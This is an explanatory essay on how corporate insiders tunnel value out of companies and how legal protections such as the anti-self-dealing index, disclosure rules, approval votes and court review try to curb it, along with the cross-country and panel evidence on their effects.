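# Which Legal Protections Curb Self-Dealing by Corporate Insiders

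## How insiders take value from a company, and what the law can do

A company belongs to its shareholders, each of whom owns a fraction of it and has a claim to the same fraction of its profits. Few of them run it. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers to make the daily decisions. In many companies, one founder, family or parent firm, called the controller, holds enough votes to decide what the company does. The other owners are called minority shareholders, even when together they hold most of the shares, as can happen when the controller's shares carry extra votes. Managers, directors and controllers are called insiders because they can all influence what the company does.

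Self-dealing is an insider's use of this power to gain at the other owners' expense. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, list outright theft, excessive pay, personal loans and share issues aimed at insiders among its forms. Economists also use the term tunneling for the transfer of value out of a company to those who control it. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2014), in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, trace the word to the Czech Republic in the late 1990s, just after the state had privatized much of the economy.

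Insiders usually tunnel, or take value from a company, through related-party transactions. These are deals between the company and an insider, or a person or firm with ties to an insider. International Accounting Standard 24, which most countries use or imitate, covers any transfer of resources, services or obligations between a company and a related party, even if no one pays for it. The Oxford law professor Luca Enriques counts 857 words in its definition of a related party. In *Related Party Transactions*, Enriques (2024) warns against equating such deals with tunneling. Many related-party transactions are fair, and a controller can also tunnel without one by having the company sell its goods too cheaply to an unrelated buyer who then pays him a kickback.

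### Cash flow, assets and shares

*Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) classifies tunneling by whether the insider takes the company's cash flow, its assets or its shares.

In cash flow tunneling, insiders take part of a company's current earnings but leave its productive assets in place. Insiders at Gazprom, the Russian gas company, sold its gas below the market price to intermediaries they controlled, so profit that belonged to all the shareholders went to the intermediaries. Such a scheme can continue for years, but if it stops, the company still has its productive assets, such as gas fields.

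In asset tunneling, a company sells assets to insiders for too little or buys assets from them for too much. Gazprom's insiders also sold gas fields and pipelines to related parties at low prices, and the company lost all future income from those assets. A company's remaining assets may also lose value if they worked better alongside the ones sold. Overpaying an insider for an asset affects the accounts differently, because accountants record the purchase at the inflated price. The company then looks as big as before but earns less on what it owns.

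Equity tunneling changes who owns how much of a company without taking assets from it. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each worth $10, and the controller holds 60 of them. He has the company issue 100 new shares to him at $1 each. The company is now worth $1,100, but it has 200 shares, so each is worth $5.50. The minority shareholders' 40 shares have fallen in value from $400 to $220. The controller's 160 shares are worth $880, and he paid $100 for the new ones, so he is $180 better off. A controller gets a similar result with a freezeout, in which he forces the minority to sell him their shares for less than they are worth. Trading on inside information is also a form of equity tunneling.

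The paper compares a company to a grove of apple trees, from which a thief can take apples, trees or claims to the grove. Real transactions can fit more than one of these categories. A loan to an insider takes cash flow if the interest rate is too low, and takes assets if the loan is so large that the company must forgo investments. It also resembles equity tunneling, because the insider can fail to repay when things go badly.

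A rule that stops one form of tunneling may do nothing about the others. *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2006) found that after Bulgaria tightened its law on equity tunneling, minority shareholders, who had suffered severe dilution, took part in new share offers on equal terms. Freezeout prices quadrupled relative to the companies' sales. But return on assets fell at companies where the risk of equity tunneling had been high, which suggests that some controllers switched to taking cash flow. The 2011 article on tunneling finds that American law blocks brute-force schemes fairly well but often allows complicated asset deals, recapitalizations and very large stock awards.

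### James, Buyer and Seller

Djankov and colleagues invented a deal that lawyers anywhere could assess. A Mr. James owns 60% of Buyer, a publicly traded company, and 90% of Seller, which runs hardware stores. He sits on Buyer's five-member board, to which he has appointed two directors, and his son is Buyer's chief executive. Seller has closed many of its stores and has idle trucks. James proposes that Buyer buy the trucks for cash, at a price equal to a tenth of Buyer's assets, and argues that Buyer could use them to expand its sales. They put the case to law firms around the world and turned the answers for 72 countries into the anti-self-dealing index, a score from 0 to 1 for the legal hurdles to such a deal.

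If Buyer pays $100 more than the trucks are worth, Buyer loses $100 and Seller gains $100. Each company's owners share its loss or gain in proportion to their stakes.

| | Through Buyer | Through Seller | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | −$60 | +$90 | +$30 |
| Buyer's other owners | −$40 | | −$40 |
| Seller's other owners | | +$10 | +$10 |
| All owners | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

James has made $30 by moving money between two companies that he already controlled. In general, the controller's gain G is the overpayment T multiplied by the difference between his stake in the company that receives the money, s, and his stake in the company that pays it, b:

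G = T × (s − b)

If James owns 90% of Seller and 60% of Buyer, he gains $100 × (0.9 − 0.6) = $30 when Buyer overpays Seller by $100. With equal stakes he would gain nothing, and with a larger stake in Buyer than in Seller he would want Buyer to pay too little. The temptation is greatest for a controller who owns little of the paying company but controls its votes. If James owned all of Seller and only 10% of Buyer, but still controlled Buyer through shares with extra votes, he would gain $90 from every $100 overpaid. Enriques cites consistent evidence from Korea, where a wider gap between ownership and control was associated with more related-party transactions.

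So far the owners as a group end where they began, but James would also agree to a deal that destroyed value. Suppose Buyer has no real use for the trucks and the purchase costs it $140 for every $100 Seller gains. James loses $84 through Buyer and gains $90 through Seller, so he is still $6 ahead, while the owners together are $40 poorer. Enriques likewise argues that, in setting strategy, a controller who can tunnel will favor the projects that let him extract the most over those that make the company most valuable.

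### When a penalty is large enough

Insiders, Enriques writes, will take as much as they expect to get away with, after allowing for the chance of detection and punishment and for any bad feeling about breaking a rule or a social norm. Leave the bad feeling aside, assume that the insider cares only about his average return, and the calculation is short. With probability p the authorities or the other owners catch him, a court unwinds the deal so that he loses G, and he pays a penalty F on top. With probability 1 − p he keeps G. His expected return is

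(1 − p) × G − p × F

and the deal stops being worth it when this falls below zero, that is, when

F > G × (1 − p) / p

James stands to gain $30. If p, his chance of being caught, is 0.5, a penalty F above $30, on top of repaying the gain, deters him. If p is 0.05, F must be above $570, nineteen times the gain. An order only to give the money back sets F at zero and never deters him fully, because his expected return stays positive as long as he has any chance of escape. That return is $15 when p is 0.5 and $28.50 when p is 0.05.

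The true p is probably lower than it looks, because James is penalized only if outsiders notice the deal, sue, and win. Suppose they notice half of such deals, sue over half of those, and win 40% of the suits. Then p is 0.1, and the penalty has to exceed $270.

Penalties on this scale were not common in 2003, the year whose laws Djankov and colleagues surveyed. If James hid his interest and his son pushed the purchase through without approval, 86% of the countries had criminal sanctions for him. If he made every disclosure and obtained every approval, but Buyer still overpaid, only 36% could even fine him. So F was often close to zero for a controller who followed the procedure.

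Raising the penalty can deter fair deals as well as unfair ones, because judges make mistakes. Suppose James would make $20 from a fair deal that also benefits Buyer's other owners. If judges mistake one fair deal in twenty for an unfair one, unwind it and impose the $570 penalty, his expected return is 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $570, a loss of $9.50. He therefore drops the deal, and both he and the other owners miss out on their gains.

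### Neither a ban nor a free hand

How much that error matters depends on how many good deals there are to lose. Enriques gives the example of a company whose laboratory has begun developing a product the company cannot afford to finish. The controller may be the best buyer for the project, because he understands it and an outsider would offer less for fear of hidden faults. If he pays at least what the project is worth to the company, both sides gain. A company may also be in such difficulty that only its controller will still do business with it. Outsiders have great trouble telling these deals from bad ones. To judge the sale of the laboratory's project, they would have to know what it was worth inside the company and whether another buyer would have paid enough more to cover the cost of finding and bargaining with him.

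Some deals between a company and its owner also protect the owner's wealth from a bad government. Enriques describes an imaginary country, Tunnelland, with ruinous taxes, greedy politicians and corrupt courts, where a sensible founder keeps as little wealth as possible in the company and moves the rest to other firms he owns. This habit and the complex network of connected firms can persist even after the government improves.

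A complete ban would stop good deals along with bad ones. Enriques puts more weight on a second objection, that insiders would turn to other forms of tunneling. The ban therefore works only where courts and regulators can deal with every form of tunneling, and a country with such capable enforcers doesn't need so blunt a rule. In a country with poor enforcers, a controller can evade the ban by hiding his tie to the other party. Enriques grants that in countries with middling enforcers, even a ban that some insiders evade may make stealing harder. But he expects the ban to erode there too, because parties who regret a good deal will invoke the ban to escape it, and judges will start making exceptions. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States in the nineteenth century, when courts replaced an apparent prohibition with review for fairness.

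Some narrow bans still exist. The US Congress banned company loans to directors and executives after scandals at companies such as the telecoms firm WorldCom, and China prohibited companies from guaranteeing their shareholders' debts.

There are arguments for leaving everything to the market. Investors who expect tunneling pay less for the shares, so in a sense minority shareholders are compensated in advance. Some scholars even regard moderate tunneling as the controller's wage for building up and overseeing the company. But the controller sets this wage himself. Neither a court nor a disclosure rule can reliably establish how much he has taken, so he cannot easily promise moderation, although a founder who hopes to leave the company to his children has some reason to keep it alive. The lower share price also does harm of its own. Honest owners who cannot prove their honesty get the same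 low price and may decide not to sell shares to the public at all. Control also tends to stay with whoever can extract the most from it. Djankov and colleagues found that virtually no society leaves self-dealing transactions unregulated and none bans them all. The OECD's *The rights of shareholders and key ownership functions*, which covers 52 jurisdictions as of the end of 2024, similarly reports that all of them regulate related-party transactions but generally allow them, apart from rare cases such as certain loans to directors.

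The tools in between affect different parts of James's calculation. Mandatory disclosure raises the chance that someone notices. Ex ante approval, meaning consent from people without a conflict before the deal goes ahead, is supposed to remove the gain. It can come from independent directors or from a majority-of-minority vote, which counts only shareholders with no stake in the other side. Ex post review lets a court examine the deal afterwards. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the strictest version, entire fairness, normally requires the defendants to show that both the process and the price were fair. A shareholder can bring the case as a derivative suit, which is filed on the company's behalf and whose proceeds go to the company, or a regulator or prosecutor can bring it and add fines and prison. Lawyers call investors' votes and suits private enforcement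 and the state's work public enforcement. For countries with weak courts, some rules, such as fixed voting requirements, are meant to leave judges little to decide. Bans on insider trading cover a kind of tunneling that approval rules for company deals miss, because an insider who trades on what he knows usually trades with other investors rather than with the company.

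## Comparing countries: the anti-self-dealing index and its critics

Countries combine these tools in very different ways, so researchers can look for the effects of law by comparing countries. If strong rules against self-dealing reassure outsiders, countries with such rules should have larger stock markets. Buyers of controlling stakes should also pay a smaller premium over the market price, because they can take less from the other owners. To test these predictions, researchers have to turn each country's law into a number.

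Djankov and colleagues compared countries using the truck deal between James's two companies. They sent the facts and a questionnaire to members of Lex Mundi, an international association of law firms, and asked what binding law required, at a minimum, in May 2003. Binding law included statutes, court precedents and stock exchange rules, but not voluntary codes. Firms in 102 countries replied. After follow-up calls, the researchers kept the 72 countries whose lawyers confirmed the data. These countries accounted for 99.3% of the world's stock market value.

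Every lawyer considered the same deal, with the same ownership stakes, the same price and James's son as chief executive, so their answers are easier to compare than answers to a general question such as whether the law protects shareholders well. The case also assumes that James makes every disclosure and obtains every approval the law demands, and that he votes for the purchase wherever the law lets him. The index therefore measures how hard it is for a controller to enrich himself without breaking the rules on disclosure and approval. It does not cover corporate crime on the scale of Enron. "The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" scored fines and prison terms separately and found no link between them and larger stock markets.

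### Scoring Italy

The index is the average of two scores, one for control before the deal and one for control after it:

Before = ½ × V + ½ × D

After = ½ × P + ½ × L

Index = ½ × Before + ½ × After

V is 1 if shareholders without a conflict must approve the purchase, and 0 otherwise. D is the average of three items: what Buyer must disclose before the approval, what James must disclose, and whether an independent expert must review the deal. P covers what Buyer must disclose in its annual report and other regular filings. L is the average of five items on how easily a shareholder could win in court.

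Italy, which ranked 35th of the 72, shows how the scoring works.

| Item | Italian law in May 2003 | Score | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by disinterested shareholders | None; disinterested directors approve | 0 | 1/4 |
| Disclosure by Buyer before approval | None; a public document follows within 15 days | 0 | 1/12 |
| Disclosure by James before approval | He tells the other directors and the internal auditor about his stake in Seller | 1 | 1/12 |
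| Independent review | Only the company's internal auditor | 0 | 1/12 |
| Disclosure in regular filings | Full | 1 | 1/4 |
| Standing to sue for the company | Holders of 5% can sue | 1 | 1/20 |
| Undoing the deal | Generally impossible after proper approval | 0 | 1/20 |
| James's liability | None if he abstained | 0 | 1/20 |
| Directors' liability | Only for negligence | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Access to evidence | A court can order an investigation, but plaintiffs must name each document they want and judges question the witnesses | 1/4 | 1/20 |

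D is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, so the score before the deal is 0.17. L is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 5, or 0.35, so the score after the deal is 0.68. The two scores average 0.42. Italian law relied on public disclosure after the deal and on the good faith of the disinterested directors. Those directors owed their seats to James, and a court was unlikely to find them negligent if the purchase had a plausible business purpose.

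A country's score depends heavily on the weights. If Italy had required a shareholder vote and changed nothing else, its score would have risen from 0.42 to 0.67, above the average for common law countries. The right to sue counts for only a twentieth of the index, so a country that denied shareholders any way to sue on the company's behalf would lose just 0.05, even though its rules on evidence and liability would then be of little use to them. James's risk is the product of the chances that outsiders notice the deal, sue and win, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. The index instead adds up the protections, so a high score on one can offset the absence of another. Djankov and colleagues got similar results with other weights, derived statistically from how the items vary together, but that version is also a sum.

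Some scores also depend on the coder's judgment. If a coder decided that Italian law required James to disclose only that he had a conflict, without giving details, the score for that item would fall to one half and Italy's total to 0.38. In the 2005 version of the index, Djankov and colleagues ranked Italy 42nd and the United Kingdom fifth. In the published version, they ranked Italy 35th and the United Kingdom third, although both versions describe the law of May 2003.

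### Common law and civil law

The published scores run from 0.08 in Ecuador to 1.00 in Singapore, with an average of 0.44. They differ most by legal origin, the family a country's law belongs to. Common law developed in England and spread to its colonies. Civil law has French, German and Scandinavian branches.

| Legal origin | Before the deal | After the deal | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
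| French civil law | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| German civil law | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Scandinavian civil law | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| All civil law | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Disinterested shareholders had to approve James's deal in 48% of common law countries and 16% of civil law countries. In a fifth of the civil law countries, the chief executive, James's son, could approve it alone, which no common law country allowed. Once the deal was done, 52% of common law countries held James liable if it was merely unfair or prejudicial, compared with 6% of civil law countries. Two-thirds of the civil law countries gave shareholders no way to undo the deal.

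Wealth does not explain the pattern. The correlation between the index and income per head was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance, and Switzerland and the Netherlands were rich but had weak rules. "The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" begins its explanation of the gap between legal families with old legal principles such as the fiduciary duty of directors.

### What goes with a higher score

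Djankov and colleagues then used regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while others are held constant. For the size of the stock market the equation was:

market value / GDP = a + b × score + c × ln(income per head) + d × ln(days to collect on a bounced check) + error

The last control is a rough measure of how well courts work. The paper uses the same equation for four other outcomes. One is the block premium, the extra price per share that a buyer pays for a controlling stake. Economists use it to measure what control is worth to its holder, including whatever he can take from the other shareholders.

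"The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" reports most of its results as the change associated with a two-standard-deviation rise in a score. For the score that covers protections before a deal, this is a rise of about 0.67, or two-thirds of the scale. Italy would have had to go from 0.17 to 0.83, and no country could score that high without requiring a shareholder vote.

| Outcome | Average | Higher score before the deal | Higher score after the deal |
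|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value relative to GDP | 59% | 32 points higher | 34 points higher |
| Block premium | 11% | 9 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Domestic listed companies per million people | | No clear change | 67% more |
| Share sales by newly listed companies, relative to GDP | | Higher by over half the average | Higher by over half the average |
| Share of large companies held by their top three owners | 47% | No clear change | 9 points lower |

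These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. Based on the standard errors, the 95% range is roughly 2 to 62 points for the 32-point estimate and 10 to 58 points for the 34-point estimate. The block premium figures come from only 39 countries. Two of them, Brazil and Mexico, had premiums close to 50%, but the result stays statistically significant without them.

The evidence for the index is weakest on ownership concentration, which had no clear relation to the index as a whole or to the rules that apply before a deal. Ownership was less concentrated only where the rules that apply after a deal were strong. In theory, good protection should let founders sell down their stakes, because outsiders will pay a fair price and no longer need a large block of their own for safety.

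Some countries also fit badly. McGraw Hill's *Measures of Country Governance* lists the 2005 scores beside the size of each country's stock market, and a few of its rows show the exceptions.

| Country | Index (2005 version) | Stock market value relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.00 | 165% |
| United Kingdom | 0.93 | 158% |
| China | 0.78 | 43% |
| Indonesia | 0.68 | 25% |
| United States | 0.65 | 142% |
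| Italy | 0.39 | 53% |
| Switzerland | 0.27 | 249% |
| Netherlands | 0.21 | 132% |
| Mexico | 0.18 | 22% |

Low incomes may account for part of the shortfall in China and Indonesia. Switzerland is harder to explain. Its rules on disclosure, approval and lawsuits strongly favored insiders, yet its stock market was worth two and a half times its annual output. Djankov and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some protection in Swiss law or outside it, or that the vast funds managed by Swiss banks inflated share prices. Switzerland's low score and huge market reduce the estimated effect of the law, but the researchers got similar results when they capped the most extreme values. The Swiss case therefore has little effect on the average relationship, but it shows that a country can have a large stock market without strong formal rules against self-dealing.

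The relationship is less robust when the regressions include other measures of law. Djankov and colleagues added a score for prospectus disclosure, which covers what a company must reveal when it first sells shares to the public. In the 49 countries with data, that score predicted all five outcomes and the anti-self-dealing index no longer predicted any of them. The two scores have a correlation of 0.67, since countries that require disclosure in one setting tend to require it in the other. With so few countries, a regression can hardly separate their effects. Adding a survey measure of tax evasion also weakened the results, and the index kept a clear link only to the block premium. The results held when they added newspaper circulation, a proxy for press scrutiny.

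Countries adopt several protections together, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of any one rule, such as the shareholder vote. When the authors tested the vote by itself, it was associated with larger markets and lower block premiums, but so was disclosure.

### Law on paper and law in practice

The lawyers described what the law said, which can differ from what companies do. In France, disinterested shareholders had to approve James's deal unless its terms were "normal". Djankov and colleagues assumed that James would claim this exception, so France scored zero for a vote. In practice, French companies almost always held one, because a court could cancel a harmful deal made without it. The United Kingdom, by contrast, got full marks for standing to sue, although a shareholder had to prove a fraud on the minority and rarely tried. Djankov and colleagues checked that a different score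 for the United Kingdom would not change their results.

If these errors are random, they make the law look less important than it is. But if countries with strong rules also tend to have honest judges and an alert press, some of the benefit attributed to the law comes from the judges and the press. The control for bounced checks removes only part of this problem. Collecting on a check is a simple claim for a known sum, whereas a court hearing a case against James has to decide what a fleet of used trucks was worth and whether the directors took enough care. "The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" has no data on how often courts or regulators acted against self-dealing.

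A published ranking can also widen the gap between written law and its enforcement, because a government can improve its position by amending the rules being scored, whether or not its courts apply them. The World Bank later scored countries on a version of James's deal in its annual *Doing Business* reports. It discontinued the reports in 2021 after finding irregularities in their data.

### Legal origin as an instrument

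Even a perfect index would not establish that strong legal protections cause stock markets to grow. Parliament may write strong rules because the market is already large, since a country with many small investors has many voters who want protection.

Economists often deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that changes the law, was not caused by the stock market, and affects the market only through the law. Legal origin looks promising because most countries acquired their legal family through conquest or colonization, long before they had much of a stock market, so today's market cannot have caused it.

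The calculation has two steps. Djankov and colleagues first estimated that a common law country scores 0.31 higher on the index than a civil law country with similar income and courts. Their results also imply that such a country has a stock market larger by about 45 points of GDP. If legal origin affects the market only through the rules on self-dealing, those rules must be responsible for all 45 points, and the effect of moving from 0 to 1 on the index is

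45 / 0.31 ≈ 144 points of GDP

The simple regression had put this effect at 84 points. The larger figure assumes that the 45 points came only from the rules on self-dealing, but common law countries also tend to have stricter securities laws and other rules that favor shareholders. If half of the 45 points came from those other rules, the effect of the rules on self-dealing would be about 72 points, below the simple estimate. The data don't show what the right share is.

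The authors raise this objection and write that there is no good solution. As a partial remedy, they combined the anti-self-dealing index with three other measures of shareholder protection and used legal origin as an instrument for the combined measure, which predicted every outcome except ownership concentration. This makes it more plausible that shareholder law as a whole matters, but it no longer isolates the effect of self-dealing rules. The approach also doesn't account for any influence of legal origin unrelated to shareholders, such as its effect on courts in general.

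### The older index and its recoding

Three of the four economists behind the anti-self-dealing index had helped create an earlier index. In 1998 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny published the anti-director rights index, which scored 49 countries by giving one point for each of six shareholder rights their laws provided. These rights included voting by mail, the first chance to buy newly issued shares, and the ability to call a shareholder meeting with 10% of the shares or less. Common law countries scored higher, and countries with higher scores tended to have larger stock markets and less concentrated ownership. More than a hundred published papers later used the index.

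The antidirector rights index had vague definitions and relied mainly on secondary sources, such as accounting firms' country guides, without help from local lawyers. For *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), Spamann worked with leading local lawyers to collect the law again for 46 of the countries. He checked their answers against statutes and cases and wrote a 15-page protocol for coding them. He had to correct 33 of the 46 scores. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.53, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

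Many of the errors came from scoring similar laws differently. Austria and Germany had almost identical laws giving shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, but only Austria got the point. Finland and the United States both allowed companies to adopt cumulative voting, which helps a minority elect a director, without making it the default, but only the United States got the point. Another item asked whether minority shareholders could go to court over certain decisions or make the company buy them out. By Spamann's reading, 44 of the 46 countries granted such a right, but the original index credited only 24. The American total fell from 5, the highest in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

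With the corrected scores, common law countries no longer had a significant lead over civil law countries, and the German legal family had the highest average. The links to stock market size and dispersed ownership also disappeared, as did a well-known finding that emerging markets with weak shareholder rights suffered deeper currency falls in the Asian crisis of 1997. Countries with better investor rights still directed capital more efficiently to growing industries. The corrections also appear in the published article, Spamann's *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010).

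This work does not recode the anti-self-dealing index, which Djankov and colleagues built more carefully than the older index. They used lawyers from the start, asked about one specific deal and went back to confirm their readings. Spamann accepts that common law countries still score higher on the newer index and that it is still strongly correlated with stock market size. He suggests that rules against tunneling may matter for markets in a way that general voting rights do not, or that large markets may encourage countries to adopt such rules.

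Spamann's work does weaken the case in other respects. When he put the anti-self-dealing index into the original equation for ownership concentration, he found no significant link, and the index did no better at explaining the Asian crisis. He also objects to legal terms that coders could interpret differently. Djankov and colleagues had revised the anti-director index in response to his early work, and one revised item covered whether shareholders could challenge decisions that were "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive". English courts have at times read such words so narrowly that they hardly help shareholders in public companies. Spamann argues that no one else can reproduce the scores without a written protocol.

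The anti-self-dealing index uses similar words in its three items on undoing the deal, James's liability and the directors' liability. Together these have a weight of 0.15, so the worry applies to a limited part of the total. The items on votes and disclosure, which have most of the weight, are easier to check against a statute. Even so, the index came without a coding protocol, and nobody has audited it as thoroughly as Spamann audited its predecessor.

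Later data on ownership fit the theory better. *Corporate Control Around the World* traced the controlling shareholders of thousands of listed companies in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012, whereas Djankov and colleagues used concentration figures from only the ten largest private companies in each country. In the larger sample, control by families and governments was pervasive in civil law countries, and shareholders' rights against self-dealing were strongly correlated with corporate control. The earlier study may therefore have failed to find a clear link partly because it had too little data. But the new result also comes from comparing countries, and causation may run the other way, since a family that controls many of a country's companies may be able to keep its law weak.

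### Following laws over time

The cross-country studies make little use of timing to tell cause from effect. Djankov and colleagues recorded the law as it stood in May 2003, but their stock market values cover 1999 to 2003, their new listings 1996 to 2000 and their block premiums 1990 to 2000. Most of the outcomes therefore predate the recorded law that is supposed to explain them. This matters little if laws rarely change, and Spamann found few changes between 1997 and 2005 in the rights he coded. But a crisis can prompt reform, so he refused to treat rules adopted after 1997 as evidence about the causes of the Asian crisis.

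*On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity...* (Spamann, 2006), an earlier paper on the anti-director index, had raised a related concern. Revising the old index saved some of its results, but the items responsible were those most open to the suspicion that markets had shaped the law.

A panel study follows the same countries over several years and compares each with its own past. In its simplest form, the size of country i's market in year t is

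M(i,t) = a(i) + b × L(i,t) + error

where L is the strength of the law and a(i) stands for everything about the country that stays the same, such as its legal origin or the habits of its banks. Taking the difference between two years gives

M(i,2) − M(i,1) = b × [L(i,2) − L(i,1)] + change in error

The constant a(i) has dropped out. Swiss banks may have made the Swiss market large in every year, but they no longer distort the result, which depends only on whether the market grew faster after the law became stricter.

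*Law and Financial Development* (Armour, Deakin and colleagues, 2010) reviews research at Cambridge that related changes in shareholder protection to the value of stock markets, the volume of trading and the number of listed companies, allowing for legal origin, economic development and the rule of law. The research found no evidence that legal change had a long-run effect on stock market development. One possible reason is that reforms protected shareholders more than was useful. Another is that countries had copied foreign rules that did not work in their new setting. The influence of legal origin may also be weaker than economists had supposed.

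Panel studies have problems too. If parliaments tighten the law after a boom, stronger law will coincide with a higher market even if the law has no effect. If they tighten it after a crash, a useful reform may coincide with years of falling prices and appear to have failed. Researchers can check whether the law or the market changed first, but investors may buy shares as soon as they expect a reform, so the market can change first even when the law is the cause. Slow effects are also hard to detect. A founder who trusts the new rules may take many years to sell his stake, and few data sets on the law cover that long.

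The panel result is nevertheless evidence against the large estimates from the cross-country regressions. If a stricter law added 30 points of GDP to a stock market within a decade or so, some sign of it should appear in countries that had reformed. The result is weaker evidence against rules on self-dealing in particular, because the researchers tracked shareholder protection in general, and Spamann's results suggest that much of that protection has little to do with the size of markets. A measure of the whole stock market can also hide effects that offset each other, as in Bulgaria, where some controlling shareholders seem to have responded to the reform of equity tunneling by taking cash flow instead.

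## Mandatory disclosure of deals with insiders

Buyer's other owners cannot object to the purchase of the trucks if they don't know that James also owns most of Seller. Disclosure rules therefore require James to tell the board about his interest, since he may be the only person who knows its full extent, and require Buyer to inform its shareholders or the public. Under the 2003 laws that Djankov and colleagues surveyed, James would have faced up to three years in prison in Italy, and up to seven in the United Kingdom, for hiding his conflict.

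How shareholders can use a report depends on when they get it. In the United Kingdom, Buyer had to send them a circular before the deal, while they could still refuse it. The circular set out the directors' interests and included a statement from the disinterested directors, advised by an independent expert, that the purchase was fair. In Italy, the public document gave the price, the reasons for the deal and James's stakes in both companies, but it followed within 15 days after the deal, too late for shareholders to stop it. Where a purchase appears only in the annual accounts, shareholders may learn of it more than a year later. Buyer had to make full disclosure in advance in 57% of common law countries and 25% of civil law countries.

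### How a report restrains an insider

Djankov and colleagues suggest that disclosure may work because the press criticizes bad deals or large outside shareholders take action. They do not expect small shareholders to study circulars closely. The press and large shareholders need a public report, because they are much less likely to see one that goes only to James's board.

Disclosure can also cost James money by lowering Buyer's share price. Suppose Buyer is worth $1,000 after the purchase and has 100 shares, of which James holds 60. Investors read about the trucks, fear more such deals and offer only $8 for shares worth $10. If James plans no further deals and neither he nor Buyer needs to sell shares, the low price costs him nothing. But suppose Buyer has to raise $400 for a new warehouse. At $10 it would issue 40 shares, and James would own 60 of 140 shares in a company worth $1,400,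 a stake of $600. At $8 it has to issue 50 shares, and his stake is worth only $560. He has lost $40, more than the $30 he made on the trucks. If Buyer needed only $200, he would lose $24, less than he made on the trucks. The share price therefore does little to restrain a controller who doesn't need outside money.

Large investors can discourage self-dealing by threatening to sell their shares. *Opening the door* (2026) tested this in China with a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at companies that a reform opened to foreign investors with changes at other companies over the same period. The companies opened to foreign investors significantly reduced their related-party transactions and rose in value. The effect was stronger where the shares were easy to trade and where managers' own wealth depended more on the share price, as one would expect if managers feared a sell-off.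 By contrast, Hwang, Zhang and Zhu, in *Related Party Transactions and Institutional Investors in Chinese Listed Companies*, found that institutional investors bought or sold shares when companies announced related-party transactions but had no significant effect on how much companies used them.

A published report can also help a shareholder in court. Italian plaintiffs had to name each document they wanted, which they could hardly do for a deal they had never heard of. With a report, plaintiffs at least know the price and the parties, so they can start working out which documents to request.

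### What the accounts must show

The main standard for company accounts is the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures*. It is meant only to ensure that accounts draw attention to the possibility that related parties have affected a company's profits or financial position.

A company's related parties include anyone who controls it or has significant influence over it, its directors and senior managers, their close family, companies that any of these people control, and other members of the same corporate group. Seller is related to Buyer because James controls both. His son is related to Buyer both as James's child and as its chief executive. Those preparing the accounts must consider the substance of a relationship as well as its legal form.

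A company must name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it, even if it has had no dealings with them. The standard requires this because a parent can affect a subsidiary without any transaction, for example by telling it not to do research. If there were transactions, the company must disclose the nature of the relationship, the amounts, any balance still owed and its terms, guarantees, and provisions for debts that the related party may not pay. It must also disclose what directors and senior managers earned. A company can describe a deal as equivalent to one at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would agree to, only if it can substantiate the claim.

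A reader of Buyer's accounts might still learn little about the trucks. Seller belongs to the category "other related parties", and Buyer can combine similar purchases in that category unless readers need separate figures to understand the effect on the accounts. A deal worth a tenth of Buyer's assets probably needs its own figure, but a series of smaller ones may not. The standard also does not specifically require Buyer to name Seller or explain why it wanted the trucks. In 2004 the committee that interprets the standards declined to take up a proposal to require disclosure of each transaction's purpose and the related parties' identities.

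State-owned companies are partly exempt. They must describe individually significant deals with the government, or with other companies tied to the same government, but need only indicate the overall extent of the rest.

### What Hong Kong requires at once

Stock exchanges can require more detail, and require it sooner. *Connected Transactions*, a chapter of the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) listing rules, covers deals between a listed company and its directors, large shareholders and their associates. The company must announce such a deal as soon as practicable after the parties agree on the terms.

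| | IAS 24 | Hong Kong listing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time of disclosure | In the financial statements | Soon after agreement, and again in the annual report |
| Identity of the other party | Type of relationship | Names and ultimate owners |
| Price | Amount, possibly combined with similar deals | Price and terms of the deal |
| What the insider originally paid for an asset he sells to the company | No specific requirement | Required |
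| Purpose of the deal | No specific requirement | Required in the annual report |

The price the insider originally paid is particularly useful to know. If Seller bought the trucks last year for $60 and now wants $160, investors can ask what has made them more valuable.

Hong Kong also has rules for deals that continue over time, such as regular sales of raw materials to a controller's other company. These deals need a written agreement that explains how payments are calculated and normally lasts no more than three years. The company sets an annual monetary limit, and its independent directors and auditors report on the arrangement every year. These rules address the kind of cash flow tunneling that occurred at Gazprom, where each sale might have looked like ordinary business.

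Small deals on normal commercial terms are exempt from some or all of the requirements. A deal is exempt from all of them if it is below 0.1% of the company's size on each of several measures, or below 5% and worth less than HK$3 million. The company must announce any other deal below 5%, but does not need a circular or a shareholder vote. James's purchase would be too large for these exemptions unless Buyer were a very small company.

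### Effects on share prices

The best-known study of mandatory disclosure and share prices concerns company reporting in general. In 1964 the US Congress extended the reporting duties of exchange-listed companies to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the newly covered companies with similar exchange-listed companies that the law did not affect. Between the first proposal and the law's entry into force, shares in the most affected companies outperformed by 11.5% to 22.1%. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

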